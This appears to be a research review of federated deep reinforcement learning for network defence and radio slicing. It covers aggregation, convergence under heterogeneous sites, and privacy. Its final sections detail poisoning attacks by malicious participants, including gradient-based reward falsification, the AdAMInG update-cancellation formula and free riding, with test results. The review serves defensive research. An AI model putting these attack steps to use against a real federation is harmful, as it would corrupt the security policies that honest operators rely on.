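# Federated deep reinforcement learning for network security: poisoning, privacy and the aggregation of shared policies

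## What do agents share when they learn to protect or run a network together?

In federated reinforcement learning (FRL), several agents each learn by trial and error in their own environment and periodically combine what they have learned into one shared policy, without sharing the records they learned from. The agents may belong to telecommunications operators, to organisations that defend their own computer networks, or to single devices such as radio sensors. They exchange either the numbers inside a neural network, called parameters, or the corrections that training would make to them, called gradients. Researchers have proposed FRL for defending networks against intruders and for dividing network capacity among users. In both uses, a dishonest member could corrupt the policy that all the others use, and someone could infer members' private data from the parameters or gradients they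 exchange. Most theoretical work on the first risk uses standard control exercises such as Cart Pole, in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart, and fewer experiments use network tasks.

### A network defender and a slicing agent

In each state, a reinforcement learning agent takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The action also influences the next state. The agent's policy, here a neural network, maps its observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

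CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition set in a simulated company network, supplies a concrete defender. As Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) set out in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, the network has three subnets. The attacker starts with root access, meaning full control, on one user's machine in the first subnet and tries to reach an operational server in the third. The defender sees only part of this. At each time step it picks one of 145 actions: it can scan the network, examine a single machine, set up a decoy service, remove an intruder, restore a machine to a clean state, or do nothing. Removal fails once the intruder has root access. Restoration works even then, but it has a price, as the reward for each step shows:

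$$R = -0.1\,(h-1) - s - c - 10\,i$$

Here *h* and *s* are the numbers of user hosts and servers on which the attacker has root access, *c* is 1 if the defender has just restored a machine, and *i* is 1 if the attacker has just disrupted the operational server. The formula leaves out one host because the defender cannot dislodge the attacker from its starting point. If the attacker holds three hosts and one server, a defender that does nothing loses 1.2 points at every step. Restoring the server loses 1 point once but ends a loss of 1 point per step, so the defender recovers the point quickly, whereas recovering the point lost by restoring a user's machine takes ten steps. A perfect score is zero. The leading entry lost about 3.5 points over 30 steps against an attacker that knew the layout of the network.

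None of these actions disconnects a machine, but other designs include isolation. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026) train agents for small electricity networks that can disconnect from their neighbours when an attack threatens to spread. The agents' reward includes a heavy penalty for customers who lose power as a result.

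The second kind of agent works on network slicing, the division of one physical network into virtual networks with different service guarantees. In *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Open RAN Slicing in 6G Networks*, Abouaomar, Taik and colleagues (2022) simulate three virtual operators that rent bandwidth on one base station. Each serves up to five users, some of whom need a high data rate and others a short delay. The state is the type and channel quality of each user, ten numbers in all, with zeros for absent users. The action is five bandwidth fractions, none above 0.3. The reward is the sum of the data rates of the users who need a high rate and the inverse delays of those who need a short delay, minus 0.1 whenever a user gets less than the guaranteed minimum rate or waits longer than the permitted maximum. Smaller penalties apply when the fractions add up to more than the available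 bandwidth.

### How the agents learn

Two families of learning algorithm account for nearly all the evidence. Q-learning estimates a quantity *Q(s, a)*, the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent then takes the action with the highest value. A deep Q-network (DQN) computes these values with a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters θ to shrink the error

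$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\theta^-}(s',a')-Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

where *r* is the reward just received, *s′* the next state and γ the discount, a number between 0 and 1. The first two terms form a better-informed estimate of the action's worth, because they contain one reward that the agent has actually observed. The loss measures how far the old estimate lay from it. The symbol θ⁻ marks an older copy of the network, which training refreshes only now and then so that the target does not shift at every step. The agent keeps its past experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, consider this family a natural fit for actions that one can list, like the defender's 145, and impractical for continuous quantities such as shares of bandwidth.

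Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, lets the agent play through *B* episodes and computes

$$g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\Big[\sum_{h}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_h^k\mid s_h^k)\Big]\Big[\sum_{h}\gamma^h r_h^k-b\Big]$$

The first bracket is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the actions of episode *k* more likely. The second is the reward of that episode minus a constant *b*. The update therefore makes the agent's actions more likely if the episode's reward was above *b* and less likely if it was below. Many of the systems on real network tasks combine the two families, with an "actor" network that holds the policy and a "critic" network that estimates values to steady the actor's training. The slicing agents and the microgrid agents both use this actor-critic design.

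### One round of federation

A round begins when a central server sends the current policy to the participants. Each participant lets its agent act in its own network and trains on the resulting experience. It then returns an update, and the server merges the updates by an aggregation rule into the policy for the next round. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), whose *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* gives a compact statement of the procedure, have each participant send the gradient *g* from the formula above. Plain averaging, known as FedAvg, then moves the shared policy by the mean of the *N* gradients, scaled by a learning rate η. In the other common version participants send parameters and the server averages those:

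$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad \theta\leftarrow\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\theta_i$$

The weights *w* add up to 1 and usually reflect how much experience each participant contributed. If every participant takes exactly one gradient step of size η and all weights are equal, the two versions give the same result, but after many local steps their results differ. Each participant has moved through a series of policies, gathering new experience under each, and the server receives only the end result. Abouaomar and colleagues use many local steps. Their three operators train for 500 episodes of 50 steps, or 25,000 decisions, before each of five exchanges.

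Designs also differ in how they weight participants. Abouaomar and colleagues weight each operator by its number of users. Peivand and Nosratabadi weight each microgrid by its average reward and a score for how accurately it detects attacks, both of which the microgrid calculates itself and reports to the server. This favours agents that perform well, but a dishonest participant can also falsify the figures it reports.

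Ordinary federated learning follows the same round, but each participant trains on a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning agents gather their data by acting, so each new shared policy changes the states and rewards they meet in the next round. Lu and colleagues point out that classical analyses of federated learning, which typically assume a fixed local distribution, do not capture this. A corrupted policy can therefore do harm both through the bad actions it produces and through the experience on which honest participants then train.

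### What leaves the participant, and what stays

Some designs share much less than a whole policy. Peivand and Nosratabadi split each agent's network into an encoder, which condenses the observations, and separate output layers that choose actions and estimate values. The agents share only changes to the encoder, because microgrids differ in how many batteries and adjustable lines they have and so need outputs of different sizes. The slicing agents, which have varying numbers of users, solve this problem by padding all outputs with zeros to a common length. Padding would also work for microgrids, but Peivand and Nosratabadi reject it because it would reveal what equipment each microgrid owns.

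*Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuo, Feng and colleagues, 2019), an early proposal, keeps each agent's Q-network private and shares only a small joint network built on top. Its two agents observe different features of the same events, as two hospitals might hold different recordings of one patient, and only one agent receives rewards. The agents add random noise to the outputs of their Q-networks, exchange them, and feed them into the joint network, which produces the values the rewarded agent uses to pick its actions. The two agents pass the joint network's parameters back and forth as they train it. At the other extreme, in *CyberForce* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023), small devices learn to fend off malware with deep Q-learning and send the parameters of their networks to a server.

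| Design | Task | Leaves the participant | Stays with the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Control benchmarks | Policy gradient | Trajectories |
| Abouaomar and colleagues | Radio slicing | Whole trained model | User data, replay buffer |
| Feng and colleagues | Malware on sensors | Q-network parameters | Records of device behaviour |
| Peivand and Nosratabadi | Microgrid defence | Encoder changes with added noise, mean reward, detection score | Measurements, trajectories, output layers |
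| Zhuo and colleagues | Grid-world and text tasks | Noisy Q-values, joint network, training targets | Observations, own Q-network |

FRL is horizontal when participants do the same job in separate environments, and vertical when they see or control different parts of a single environment. The slicing operators and the malware defenders use horizontal FRL, as does most of the security research. Participants don't have to be rival firms. *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource Allocation in O-RAN Slicing* (Zhang, Zhou and Erol-Kantarci, 2022) federates two applications inside one radio network, one that sets transmission power and one that assigns resources to slices.

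### Why participants would share

A defender learns from attacks, and any single network sees few of them. Feng and colleagues give this as the main reason for federation. An attack that has struck one device is still a zero-day attack, one for which no defence is ready, on every device that has not yet been hit by it. They built their system on ten Raspberry Pi sensors that monitor the radio spectrum and exposed them to six malware samples. The agents chose among four moving target defences, which disrupt attacks by changing features of a system such as its addresses or file extensions. In some scenarios, different devices faced different malware and could learn from each other's experience only through the shared network.

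Participants often have good reason not to pool their records. Virtual operators compete for the same customers and gain nothing by showing rivals how well they serve their users. Organisations that share their attack logs reveal where they are weak. The survey *Federated reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the example of banks that train an attack detector together while each bank keeps the records of attacks against it on its own server. The banks in this example send their models directly to one another, without a central server.

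The third motive is limited bandwidth, since a steady stream of measurements from many base stations would burden both links and storage. The saving from sharing models instead varies. Based on the layer sizes that Abouaomar and colleagues report, their policy network has about 126,000 parameters, while the 25,000 experiences that one operator collects in a round contain about 650,000 numbers. Sending only the policy instead of the experiences cuts the traffic to about a fifth. However, their algorithm trains three other networks of similar size, and sending all four would eliminate most of the saving.

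Sources disagree about whether sharing models protects the underlying records. The 2021 survey lists data protection as a defining feature of federated learning and says model parameters carry experience without compromising privacy. Five years later, Lu and colleagues warn that averaging parameters gives no strong guarantee and may still leak information about local training data. The later view is the safer starting point because each update is computed from the local log and may carry traces of it, even though the log itself is never shared.

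### Who may be hostile

The most powerful adversary is a compromised participant. It is called Byzantine, meaning that it may send anything, whether from malice or because of a fault. It can corrupt the experience it trains on (data poisoning) or write a harmful update directly (model poisoning), and the server then distributes the result to everyone. Fang and colleagues assume an attacker that controls several participants and wants to keep the shared policy from converging or push it towards a poor one. The attacker knows the server's aggregation rule and its own updates, and in the stronger of their two settings it also knows every honest participant's update.

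A curious server follows the protocol and leaves the policy unaltered, but studies what it receives. In plain FRL, it receives every participant's update in every round and knows who sent each one. Encrypting the connection hides the updates from eavesdroppers but not from the server. Other participants can be curious too, since each receives the shared policy. Zhuo and colleagues added noise to keep one agent from reconstructing the other's model. The usual remedies are differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to what participants release, and secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates.

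The last adversary is an outsider who never joins the federation but sends traffic, plants malware or falsifies measurements, and the agents learn from the results. Peivand and Nosratabadi distinguish this outsider, who adds a false component to sensor readings, from the dishonest microgrid, which replaces its update with an arbitrary one. Defence agents are supposed to train on attacks, so an outsider's presence is normal, but it endangers learning when the attacker can influence what the agent counts as success. In CyberForce, an anomaly detector determines the agent's reward by judging whether a countermeasure worked. Malware that fooled the detector would therefore also mistrain the agent, and the honest device would pass the error on to the federation. Fang and colleagues exclude manipulated environments and rewards from their analysis as often impractical. That seems fair for a task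 like balancing a pole on a cart, but in a defended network the attacker is part of the environment, so a guarantee that excludes such manipulation covers less than it appears to.

### Detectors and filters that resemble FRL

Federated reinforcement learning for network security is easily confused with federated intrusion detection, which trains a shared classifier to label activity as harmless or malicious. Kiely and colleagues point out that such detectors provide no countermeasure to the attacker they identify. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Temporal Graph Learning with Digital Twin--Guided Adaptive Deception* (2026), a study of medical device networks, federates both a supervised model of network activity and an actor-critic agent that selects responses, and it shows why the two need separate treatment. The server gives participants unequal weights when it merges the supervised models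 and equal weights when it merges the agents, on the ground that rewards from dissimilar participants are not directly comparable.

The other neighbouring line of work uses reinforcement learning to protect ordinary federated learning. In *Toward Securing Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks in Zero Touch B5G networks*, Ben Saad, Brik and Ksentini have ten emulated network slices jointly train a model that predicts how long a 5G core function takes to admit new devices. In each round, a deep Q-network at the central manager picks one slice as the trusted party. That slice receives everyone's updates, reduces them to two dimensions, clusters them and treats any outside its own cluster as malicious. The attacks in their tests corrupted the latency predictor, not a shared policy. With up to three malicious slices, the infected updates were visibly separate from the others in most of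 the plots. However, giving one participant all the updates conflicts with the confidentiality that led the slices to federate.

*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) gives the server a similar controller for an image classifier. For each participant, the Q-network raises, lowers or holds a trust score that sets the weight of that participant's update. A fifth of the participants were attackers who tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer. The classifier reached 61 per cent accuracy under this controller and about 16 per cent under three simpler ones. The backdoor still worked in 41 per cent of attempts, and the score for telling malicious participants from honest ones was 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5.

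## What does sharing a policy gain when every participant is honest?

A participant benefits from joining a federation if the shared policy works better in its own network than a policy it could train alone. Every protection against malicious members or curious servers reduces that gain, so the size of the gain limits how much protection participants can add before training alone would work just as well. The evidence on this gain comes from a few simulated slicing systems and from theorems about learners much simpler than a deep network.

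### Slicing agents that share

In Zhang and colleagues' system, one application sets transmission power and another divides radio spectrum among slices, each with its own deep Q-network. At every decision, both send the Q-values of their available actions to a third neural network trained to correct the two lists jointly. Each application then takes the action with the highest corrected value, and the system never averages the networks' weights.

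They simulated two base stations 500 metres apart, each with two broadband and two low-latency slices, and three users per slice. Their baseline, which they also call conventional deep reinforcement learning, trained the same two agents separately, without the third network. At 10 Mbps of broadband traffic, the heaviest load they tried, the federated agents had 11 per cent higher broadband throughput and 33 per cent lower delay in the low-latency slices. A single agent that saw everything and controlled both power and spectrum ended with a slightly higher reward than the federated pair, but it learned more slowly, which they attribute to the far larger number of combined states and actions.

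This gain comes from coordination. More power at one base station raises its capacity but interferes with its neighbour, so the best division of spectrum depends on the power setting. Separately trained agents don't take each other's choices into account. The 11 and 33 per cent figures are weak evidence of what rival operators would gain by pooling experience from separate customers, because that is a different problem.

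Abouaomar and colleagues did test pooled experience. At their three virtual operators, 25, 50 and 75 per cent of users needed short delays, and the rest needed high data rates. When the operators trained alone, their average reward fell as training went on, probably because of overfitting. The shared policy improved slowly and overtook them in the later rounds. The researchers then changed the mix of users at each operator and counted how often an allocation broke a service guarantee over 20,000 observations. The shared policy broke fewer guarantees overall, and again when they changed the number of users. They give these counts only in charts.

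The test conditions favoured sharing. The operators' new mixes of users were the old ones in a different order, so the operator that had trained with 25 per cent low-latency users now had 75 per cent, and 50 per cent in a second test. The numbers of users (5, 4 and 3) were swapped in the same way. The shared policy had therefore learned from every condition in the test, while each local policy had learned from only one. The local policies were also getting worse as they trained, which better-tuned agents might have avoided. The experiment supports the claim that a shared policy helps an operator when its traffic comes to resemble what a partner has already seen.

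Tehrani and Alsoliman (2025), in *Percentile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning and Reward Based Personalization*, looked for a benefit across ten simulated networks that differed far more. The operators promised maximum delays of 5 or 10 milliseconds, could miss that limit for 10 or 30 per cent of requests, and served two to six users with small, medium or large data requests. Once a second, each agent raised or lowered the number of radio blocks it asked for. Plain averaging of the ten policies performed poorly. The researchers then had each operator *i* run every policy *j* in its own network for ten episodes, record the mean reward *R*, and blend the policies' parameters with the weights

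$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{3R_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{3R_{ik}}}$$

This blend clearly beat plain averaging, but it did only about as well as the policies the operators had trained alone. That is unsurprising, because under the formula a policy whose mean reward is one point lower gets a twentieth of the weight. An operator whose own policy is clearly the best for its network therefore uses little else.

The experiment is a harsher test than most federations would face, because the agents trained separately and mixed their parameters afterwards, whereas FedAvg averages repeatedly during training. Tehrani and Alsoliman also tried weighting models by the similarity of the two networks' traffic and service levels, or of their trained parameters, and found no significant improvement. However, their printed formulas give more weight to less similar models, the opposite of the stated aim. If their code followed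 these formulas, the comparison did not test the intended weighting.

In their survey, Lu and colleagues describe the work of Abouaomar's group as early and list later federated designs for vehicle networks and for splitting network functions between edge and cloud. They treat the benefit as unsettled. They write that convergence slows and the policy degrades when participants' local data differ greatly, and that research is therefore turning to personalised and hierarchical federation.

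### Why more agents can learn faster

The theoretical case for sharing is strongest when all participants face the same environment. Khodadadian, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning: Linear Speedup Under Markovian Sampling*, study *N* agents that each take *T* learning steps and average their Q-tables after every *K* steps. They bound the expected squared error of the shared table by

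$$\frac{C_1}{\eta}\,c^{\,T}+\frac{C_2\,\eta\,\tau^2}{N}+C_3\,(K-1)\,\eta^2\,\tau$$

where η is the learning rate, *c* is a number slightly below 1, and τ reflects the fact that successive observations of one agent resemble each other. The first term is what remains of the initial guess, and it fades as training continues. The second is noise from random experience. Because the agents' experiences are independent, averaging divides this noise by *N*. The third term measures how far the local tables drift apart between exchanges, and it vanishes if the agents average after every step.

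With a suitable learning rate, each of *N* agents needs about 1/*N* as many steps to reach a given accuracy as it would alone, so the federation collects about as much experience in total as a single agent would. The agents also communicate little, needing only about *N* exchanges over the whole run.

The proof covers Q-tables and, for the simpler task of estimating how good a fixed policy is, values that are a weighted sum of fixed features. It does not cover deep networks, and it requires every agent to visit every state and try every action with some minimum frequency. In the Q-learning bound, the number of steps grows with the fifth power of the inverse of that frequency, so halving the frequency multiplies the bound by 32. At a site that has never seen a particular attack, the frequency is zero and the guarantee does not apply. Yet such a site has the most to gain from federation, as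 in the CyberForce scenarios where each sensor encountered different malware.

### When the sites differ

Jin, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity*, keep the same states, actions and rewards at every site but let the effects of those actions differ between sites. They prove that averaged Q-learning converges to the best values for an imaginary environment whose transition probabilities are the average of the real ones. Suppose that isolating a machine stops an intruder 90 per cent of the time at one site and 10 per cent at another. The shared table then holds the best values for a site where isolation works half the time, which is true of neither real site.

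For any policy, the difference between its average value at the real sites and its value in the imaginary one is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where κ measures how far the sites' transition probabilities lie from their average. The possible loss thus grows with heterogeneity, but the formula is a poor guide to its actual size. With γ = 0.9, the multiplier of κ is 90. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 10, so the bound is informative only when κ is below about 0.11. Jin and colleagues also show that the best common policy can depend on the states in which episodes start. In a single environment, one policy is best from every starting state.

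A small example shows where the loss comes from. Two sites see the same pattern of traffic, a large transfer to an outside address at night. At site 1 it is usually theft and at site 2 it is usually a backup. Each site has learned accurate values for three actions:

| | Block | Allow | Throttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Site 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The shared policy throttles the transfer, which is the second-best action at both sites and scores 4 points less than the best action at each. The averaging has worked correctly, because throttling has the highest average value across the two sites. More data or more participants of the same two kinds would not change the result.

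Federation can still be better for a site with little data. If site 1 trains alone, it receives a reward of 10 if it learns to block the transfer and 0 if it wrongly learns from its scarce data to allow it. The shared policy guarantees it 6, so sharing is better if the site would choose correctly less than 60 per cent of the time on its own. Once the site has enough experience to exceed that rate, it does better alone.

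The outcome also depends on how the server weights the sites. Throttling has the highest average as long as site 1 has between 40 and 60 per cent of the total weight. If the server weights participants by their number of users, as Abouaomar and colleagues do, and site 1 has 70 per cent of the users, the averages become 7, 3 and 6. The shared policy then blocks the transfer everywhere, so site 1 gets its full 10 points and site 2 gets none.

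Later theorems seem more favourable. *Towards Fast Rates for Federated and Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2024) claims that *N* agents in different environments can achieve an *N*-fold speed-up with no bias from heterogeneity. *Parameter-Free Federated TD Learning with Markov Noise in Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) also describes such speed-ups as achievable. In *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents*, Mangold, Berthier and Moulines (2025) let both the rewards and the consequences of actions differ between sites. SARSA resembles Q-learning but updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next, not the best available one. They prove a speed-up proportional to the number of agents, apart from smaller terms, and show that training settles where the sites' corrections average to zero.

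These theorems don't remove the 4-point loss in the example, because they concern progress towards a common target. In *Towards Fast Rates*, that target is the policy with the highest average reward across sites, which in the example means throttling. With more agents, training reaches this compromise sooner.

The SARSA result also requires the policy to react only weakly to differences in estimated value. Without such a condition, SARSA may never converge. The constants in the proof imply that, even with two actions, the agent can choose the better one at most about 0.3 per cent more often than the worse one. A defender that acts almost at random is useless, so the theorem shows how errors average out across sites but cannot be used to predict how quickly a working defender would learn.

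### Averaging weights is not averaging decisions

In a Q-table, each parameter is itself the value of an action, so averaging the parameters averages the values. The same holds when values are a weighted sum of fixed features. It fails for neural networks, because their outputs are not proportional to their weights and their hidden units have no fixed order. Take two tiny networks with one input *x* and two hidden units each:

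$$f_A(x)=1\cdot\max(0,\,1\cdot x)\;-\;1\cdot\max(0,\,-1\cdot x)$$
$$f_B(x)=-1\cdot\max(0,\,-1\cdot x)\;+\;1\cdot\max(0,\,1\cdot x)$$

Both networks return *x* for every input *x* and differ only in the order of their two hidden units. A server that averages them position by position combines an input weight of 1 with one of −1 and gets 0, and all the other weights also average to 0. The averaged policy therefore returns 0 whatever it observes, even though the two participants' policies agreed on every input.

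FedAvg usually avoids this because all participants start each round from the same parameters. After a little local training, a given hidden unit still has roughly the same function in every model, so the average lies close to each of them. This becomes less reliable as participants train longer between exchanges and as their environments differ more. For tables, Jin and colleagues report that averaging once, after fully separate training, lacks the convergence guarantee of repeated averaging and performs worse in tests. Late averaging, as well as conflicting needs, may therefore explain why plain averaging did poorly in Tehrani and Alsoliman's ten networks.

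Most convergence proofs for heterogeneous sites assume tabular learning, and *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists convergence with neural networks as an open question. The theory therefore supports the claims that learning is faster with more agents and that the loss is larger when sites differ more, but it gives no dependable estimate of the size of either effect for a deep slicing or defence agent.

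### Letting each site keep a policy of its own

*Beyond Easy Clients* (2026), a study of robot navigation, sorts the remedies into personalisation, regularisation and changes to the aggregation rule. Regularisation penalises a local policy for moving far from the shared one, which limits drift during training but also holds back a site that needs a different policy. The other two remedies let sites differ, but each loses some of the benefit of sharing.

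**Personal layers.** Jin and colleagues give each agent a private embedding, a short vector of trainable numbers that describes its environment, and average all the other parameters. In the example above, the vector could be +1 at site 1 and −1 at site 2, and the shared network could learn to block the transfer when the value is +1 and allow it when the value is −1. A new agent adjusts only its own vector. In their experiments on control tasks, this improved training and let the policy adapt to a new environment within a few updates. *On the Linear Speedup of Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning with Shared Representations* (2024) proves that a related design for estimating values still needs only 1/*N* as many steps.

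What a site learns in the private part of its policy does not reach the other sites. If that part is only a short vector, it can hold little, so most knowledge still spreads. In Peivand and Nosratabadi's design, microgrids keep much more private, sharing only the encoder that condenses their observations. One microgrid can pass on a better way of recognising an attack, but every other microgrid must learn the response for itself.

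**Clusters of similar sites.** A server can also group the participants and maintain one shared policy for each group. Tehrani and Alsoliman describe an earlier slicing system by Rezazadeh and colleagues that groups participants by local traffic conditions. They object that it ignores the type of service and the quality each operator has promised. Grouping by traffic would put the two sites in the example together, because their traffic looks identical, even though they need opposite actions. Grouping by reward or promised service would separate them, but participants would have to reveal more about themselves.

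Clustering also reduces the speed-up. If ten sites form two groups of five, each site needs about a fifth of the steps it would need alone, compared with a tenth in a single federation of ten identical sites. A site with unusual attacks may end up in a group of its own, where it can't contribute to other sites' policies or benefit from them. A server that filters suspicious updates may also reject that site's honest updates.

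In local fine-tuning, the participants train one shared policy, and each then continues training its own copy. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) concerns a refinement of this idea. Model-agnostic meta-learning trains a shared starting point to perform well after a few local training steps, even if it performs less well before them.

Fine-tuning needs local experience, which the site may lack. It also needs exploration. If site 1 starts from the averages 5, 5 and 6 and always takes the action with the highest value, it throttles the transfer, receives the 6 points it expected and never learns that blocking is worth 10. To find out, it has to try actions with lower estimated values, and on a live network one of those actions is letting the theft through. Further training on local traffic can also overwrite responses to attacks that only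 other members have seen, and those responses were a main reason to join.

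## How can one malicious participant corrupt the shared policy?

With plain averaging, one participant can in principle set the shared policy to anything. If *N* members have equal weight, an attacker can make the average equal chosen parameters θ\* by sending *N*θ\* minus the sum of what the other members send. Such an update is usually huge and easy to notice, and the attacker seldom knows the others' updates in advance. Research on poisoning therefore studies how much harm a member can do with updates of ordinary size and only the information the protocol provides.

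| Attack | What the malicious participant does | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| False rewards or observations | Alters the records, then trains on them as usual | Steers the policy towards worse actions |
| Random actions | Lets its agent act at random and trains on the result | Adds noise |
| Manipulated updates | Writes the gradient or parameters directly | Whatever the aggregation rule lets through |
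| Backdoor | Teaches its agent a chosen action for a chosen signal | None until the signal appears |
| Free riding | Sends back the old shared policy | Slows learning |

The crudest attacks need no skill. Fang and colleagues test agents that act at random and agents that send Gaussian noise as their update, both taken from Fan, Ma and colleagues' *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*. They also borrow two attacks that are more deliberate from supervised federated learning. One pushes individual parameters of the combined update away from their honest values, and the other maximises the overall distance between the combined update with and without the attack. Their own Normalized attack instead changes the direction of the combined update.

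A free rider wants the shared policy without doing any training. If one of four equally weighted members returns the parameters it received, the average moves in the same direction as the honest members' average step, but only three quarters as far in that round. If the server weights members by the amount of experience they claim, a free rider can slow learning further by claiming a lot. The other members also lose the chance to learn from attacks that only the free rider's network has seen. The server cannot easily tell a free rider from an honest defender whose network saw little activity that week, because that defender's policy also comes back almost unchanged.

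### False rewards

Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, treat data poisoning as an optimisation problem. All *n* agents face the same task, and the attacker controls a few of them. It may alter the states, actions or rewards in those agents' records. It sees its own data and the shared policy, but neither the honest agents' updates nor the rules by which the environment works. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker solves

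$$\min_{\hat O}\; L_A(\theta^{T})\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\hat O_j^{\,p,q},\,O_j^{\,p,q})\le\epsilon$$

Here θᵀ is the shared policy after the last round *T*, and *O* and *Ô* are the true and falsified records of corrupted agent *j* at local step *q* of round *p*. The distance *D* between them may not exceed a budget ε. *L_A* is the long-term reward of the final policy if the attacker only wants the federation to fail, or the final policy's distance from a target policy if the attacker wants a particular one. Further constraints describe an ordinary round of federation.

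The attacker cannot solve this in advance. Someone who poisons a fixed dataset can inspect all of it first, but here the later records do not yet exist and depend on the policies that the earlier rounds produce. Ma and colleagues therefore poison one step at a time. The corrupted agent acts normally, collects its true rewards *r*, computes its training objective *J*, and replaces the rewards by

$$\hat r = r-\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_r J}{\lVert\nabla_r J\rVert}$$

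The gradient measures how strongly each reward in the sequence affects the objective. If two rewards affect it in the ratio 3 to 4, an attacker with a budget of 1 subtracts 0.6 from the first and 0.8 from the second. The agent then trains on the false rewards as the protocol prescribes and sends in the result.

To attack actor-critic agents, the attacker trains two critics, one public and one private. It trains the public critic on the false rewards and sends it to the server, where it also corrupts the shared critic. The private critic, which never leaves the attacker, is trained on the true rewards. The attacker needs it because choosing the most harmful change requires knowing how good its situation is, which a critic trained on false rewards would estimate wrongly. In tests, this version did more damage than one with a single critic.

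Ma and colleagues tested the attack on standard OpenAI Gym control tasks, including Cart Pole, Inverted Pendulum, Lunar Lander and Half Cheetah. The agents learned by either vanilla policy gradient (VPG), a close relative of REINFORCE, or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They took 50 local steps in each of 200 rounds, and the server averaged their models. With a budget of 1, a single attacker could poison a federation of three or four agents, so a third or a quarter of the agents were malicious. The paper reports the losses only as curves of mean episode reward. With VPG, the gap between poisoned and clean training was very clear in Cart Pole and much smaller in Inverted Pendulum. The attack was more effective overall with PPO.

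A random attack, which subtracted an arbitrary fraction of the budget from the rewards, usually did less harm than the targeted attack and almost none against PPO. As printed, its formula cuts each reward by half a point on average. Over a 300-step episode, the longest the experiment allowed, the targeted attack makes a far smaller total change, since a budget of 1 spread evenly over 300 rewards alters each by only about 0.06. In Cart Pole, each step with the pole upright earns one point, so an agent under the random attack still gets about half a point per step and learns to balance. The targeted attack's greater effect must therefore come from which rewards it changes.

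When the number of VPG agents in Cart Pole grew from 4 to 100, the same proportion of attackers was still enough to poison the shared policy. With a budget of 100, a single attacker could poison a federation of at least 100 agents. Spread over 300 steps, however, that budget changes each reward by almost six points, about six times the normal reward for a step, so the attacker can report almost any reward it likes. A compromised participant can do this because the server never sees rewards. A small budget is a realistic limit only for an attacker who has to act through the environment.

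Ma and colleagues also prove that the attack lowers the shared objective under narrow conditions. The proof covers one attacker in one poisoned round, with one local step per agent, and assumes that the attacker's change still points in a harmful direction after averaging. The largest loss it guarantees shrinks with the square of the number of agents, so going from 4 agents to 100 divides it by 625. The journal version, *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Etesami and Rathi, 2024), also tests the attack against robust forms of FRL and reports that it lowers performance across the tasks.

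### Cancelling what the others learned

An attacker who writes its update directly can skip the training. Anwar and Raychowdhury (2021), in *Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries*, study members that work in different environments and share one policy. Their attack, AdAMInG, tries to make the server forget what honest members have learned. The attacker knows the average θ̄ that the server last sent out and the parameters θ_A that it contributed to it. From these it can work out the mean *m* of the other *n* − 1 members:

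$$m=\frac{n\bar\theta-\theta_A}{n-1}$$

In the next round it sends −λ*m*, where λ sets the size of the update. Honest parameters change little from one round to the next, so the new average is roughly

$$\bar\theta_{\text{new}}\approx\frac{n-1-\lambda}{n}\,m$$

With λ = *n* − 1 this is zero, and a policy whose parameters are all zero picks every action equally often. But that update is *n* − 1 times the usual size and would stand out. With λ = 1 the update is about as large as an honest one.

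Even then the attack can work, because it repeats every round. With 12 members and λ = 1, each round shrinks the parameters to ten twelfths of their size. If honest training adds a step *u* per round, the parameters stop growing at about 5*u*, because the sixth that the attacker removes then equals the step that the others add. With four members, they stop at *u*. The honest members keep training, but after a few rounds the shared policy no longer improves. Anwar and Raychowdhury describe the same equilibrium and find that a higher learning rate weakens the attack.

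They tested it on 12 small mazes with one attacker. At λ = 1, AdAMInG cut the rate at which honest agents reached the goal by 98 per cent. Two other attacks, random parameters and a policy trained to do as badly as possible in the attacker's own maze, were about half as effective. In a second test, four simulated drones learned to fly through different buildings from camera images, and one of the four was hostile:

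| Attack | Mean distance flown before a crash |
|---|---|
| None | 1,137 m |
| Random parameters | 1,098 m |
| Policy trained for the opposite goal | 1,076 m |
| AdAMInG | 6 m |

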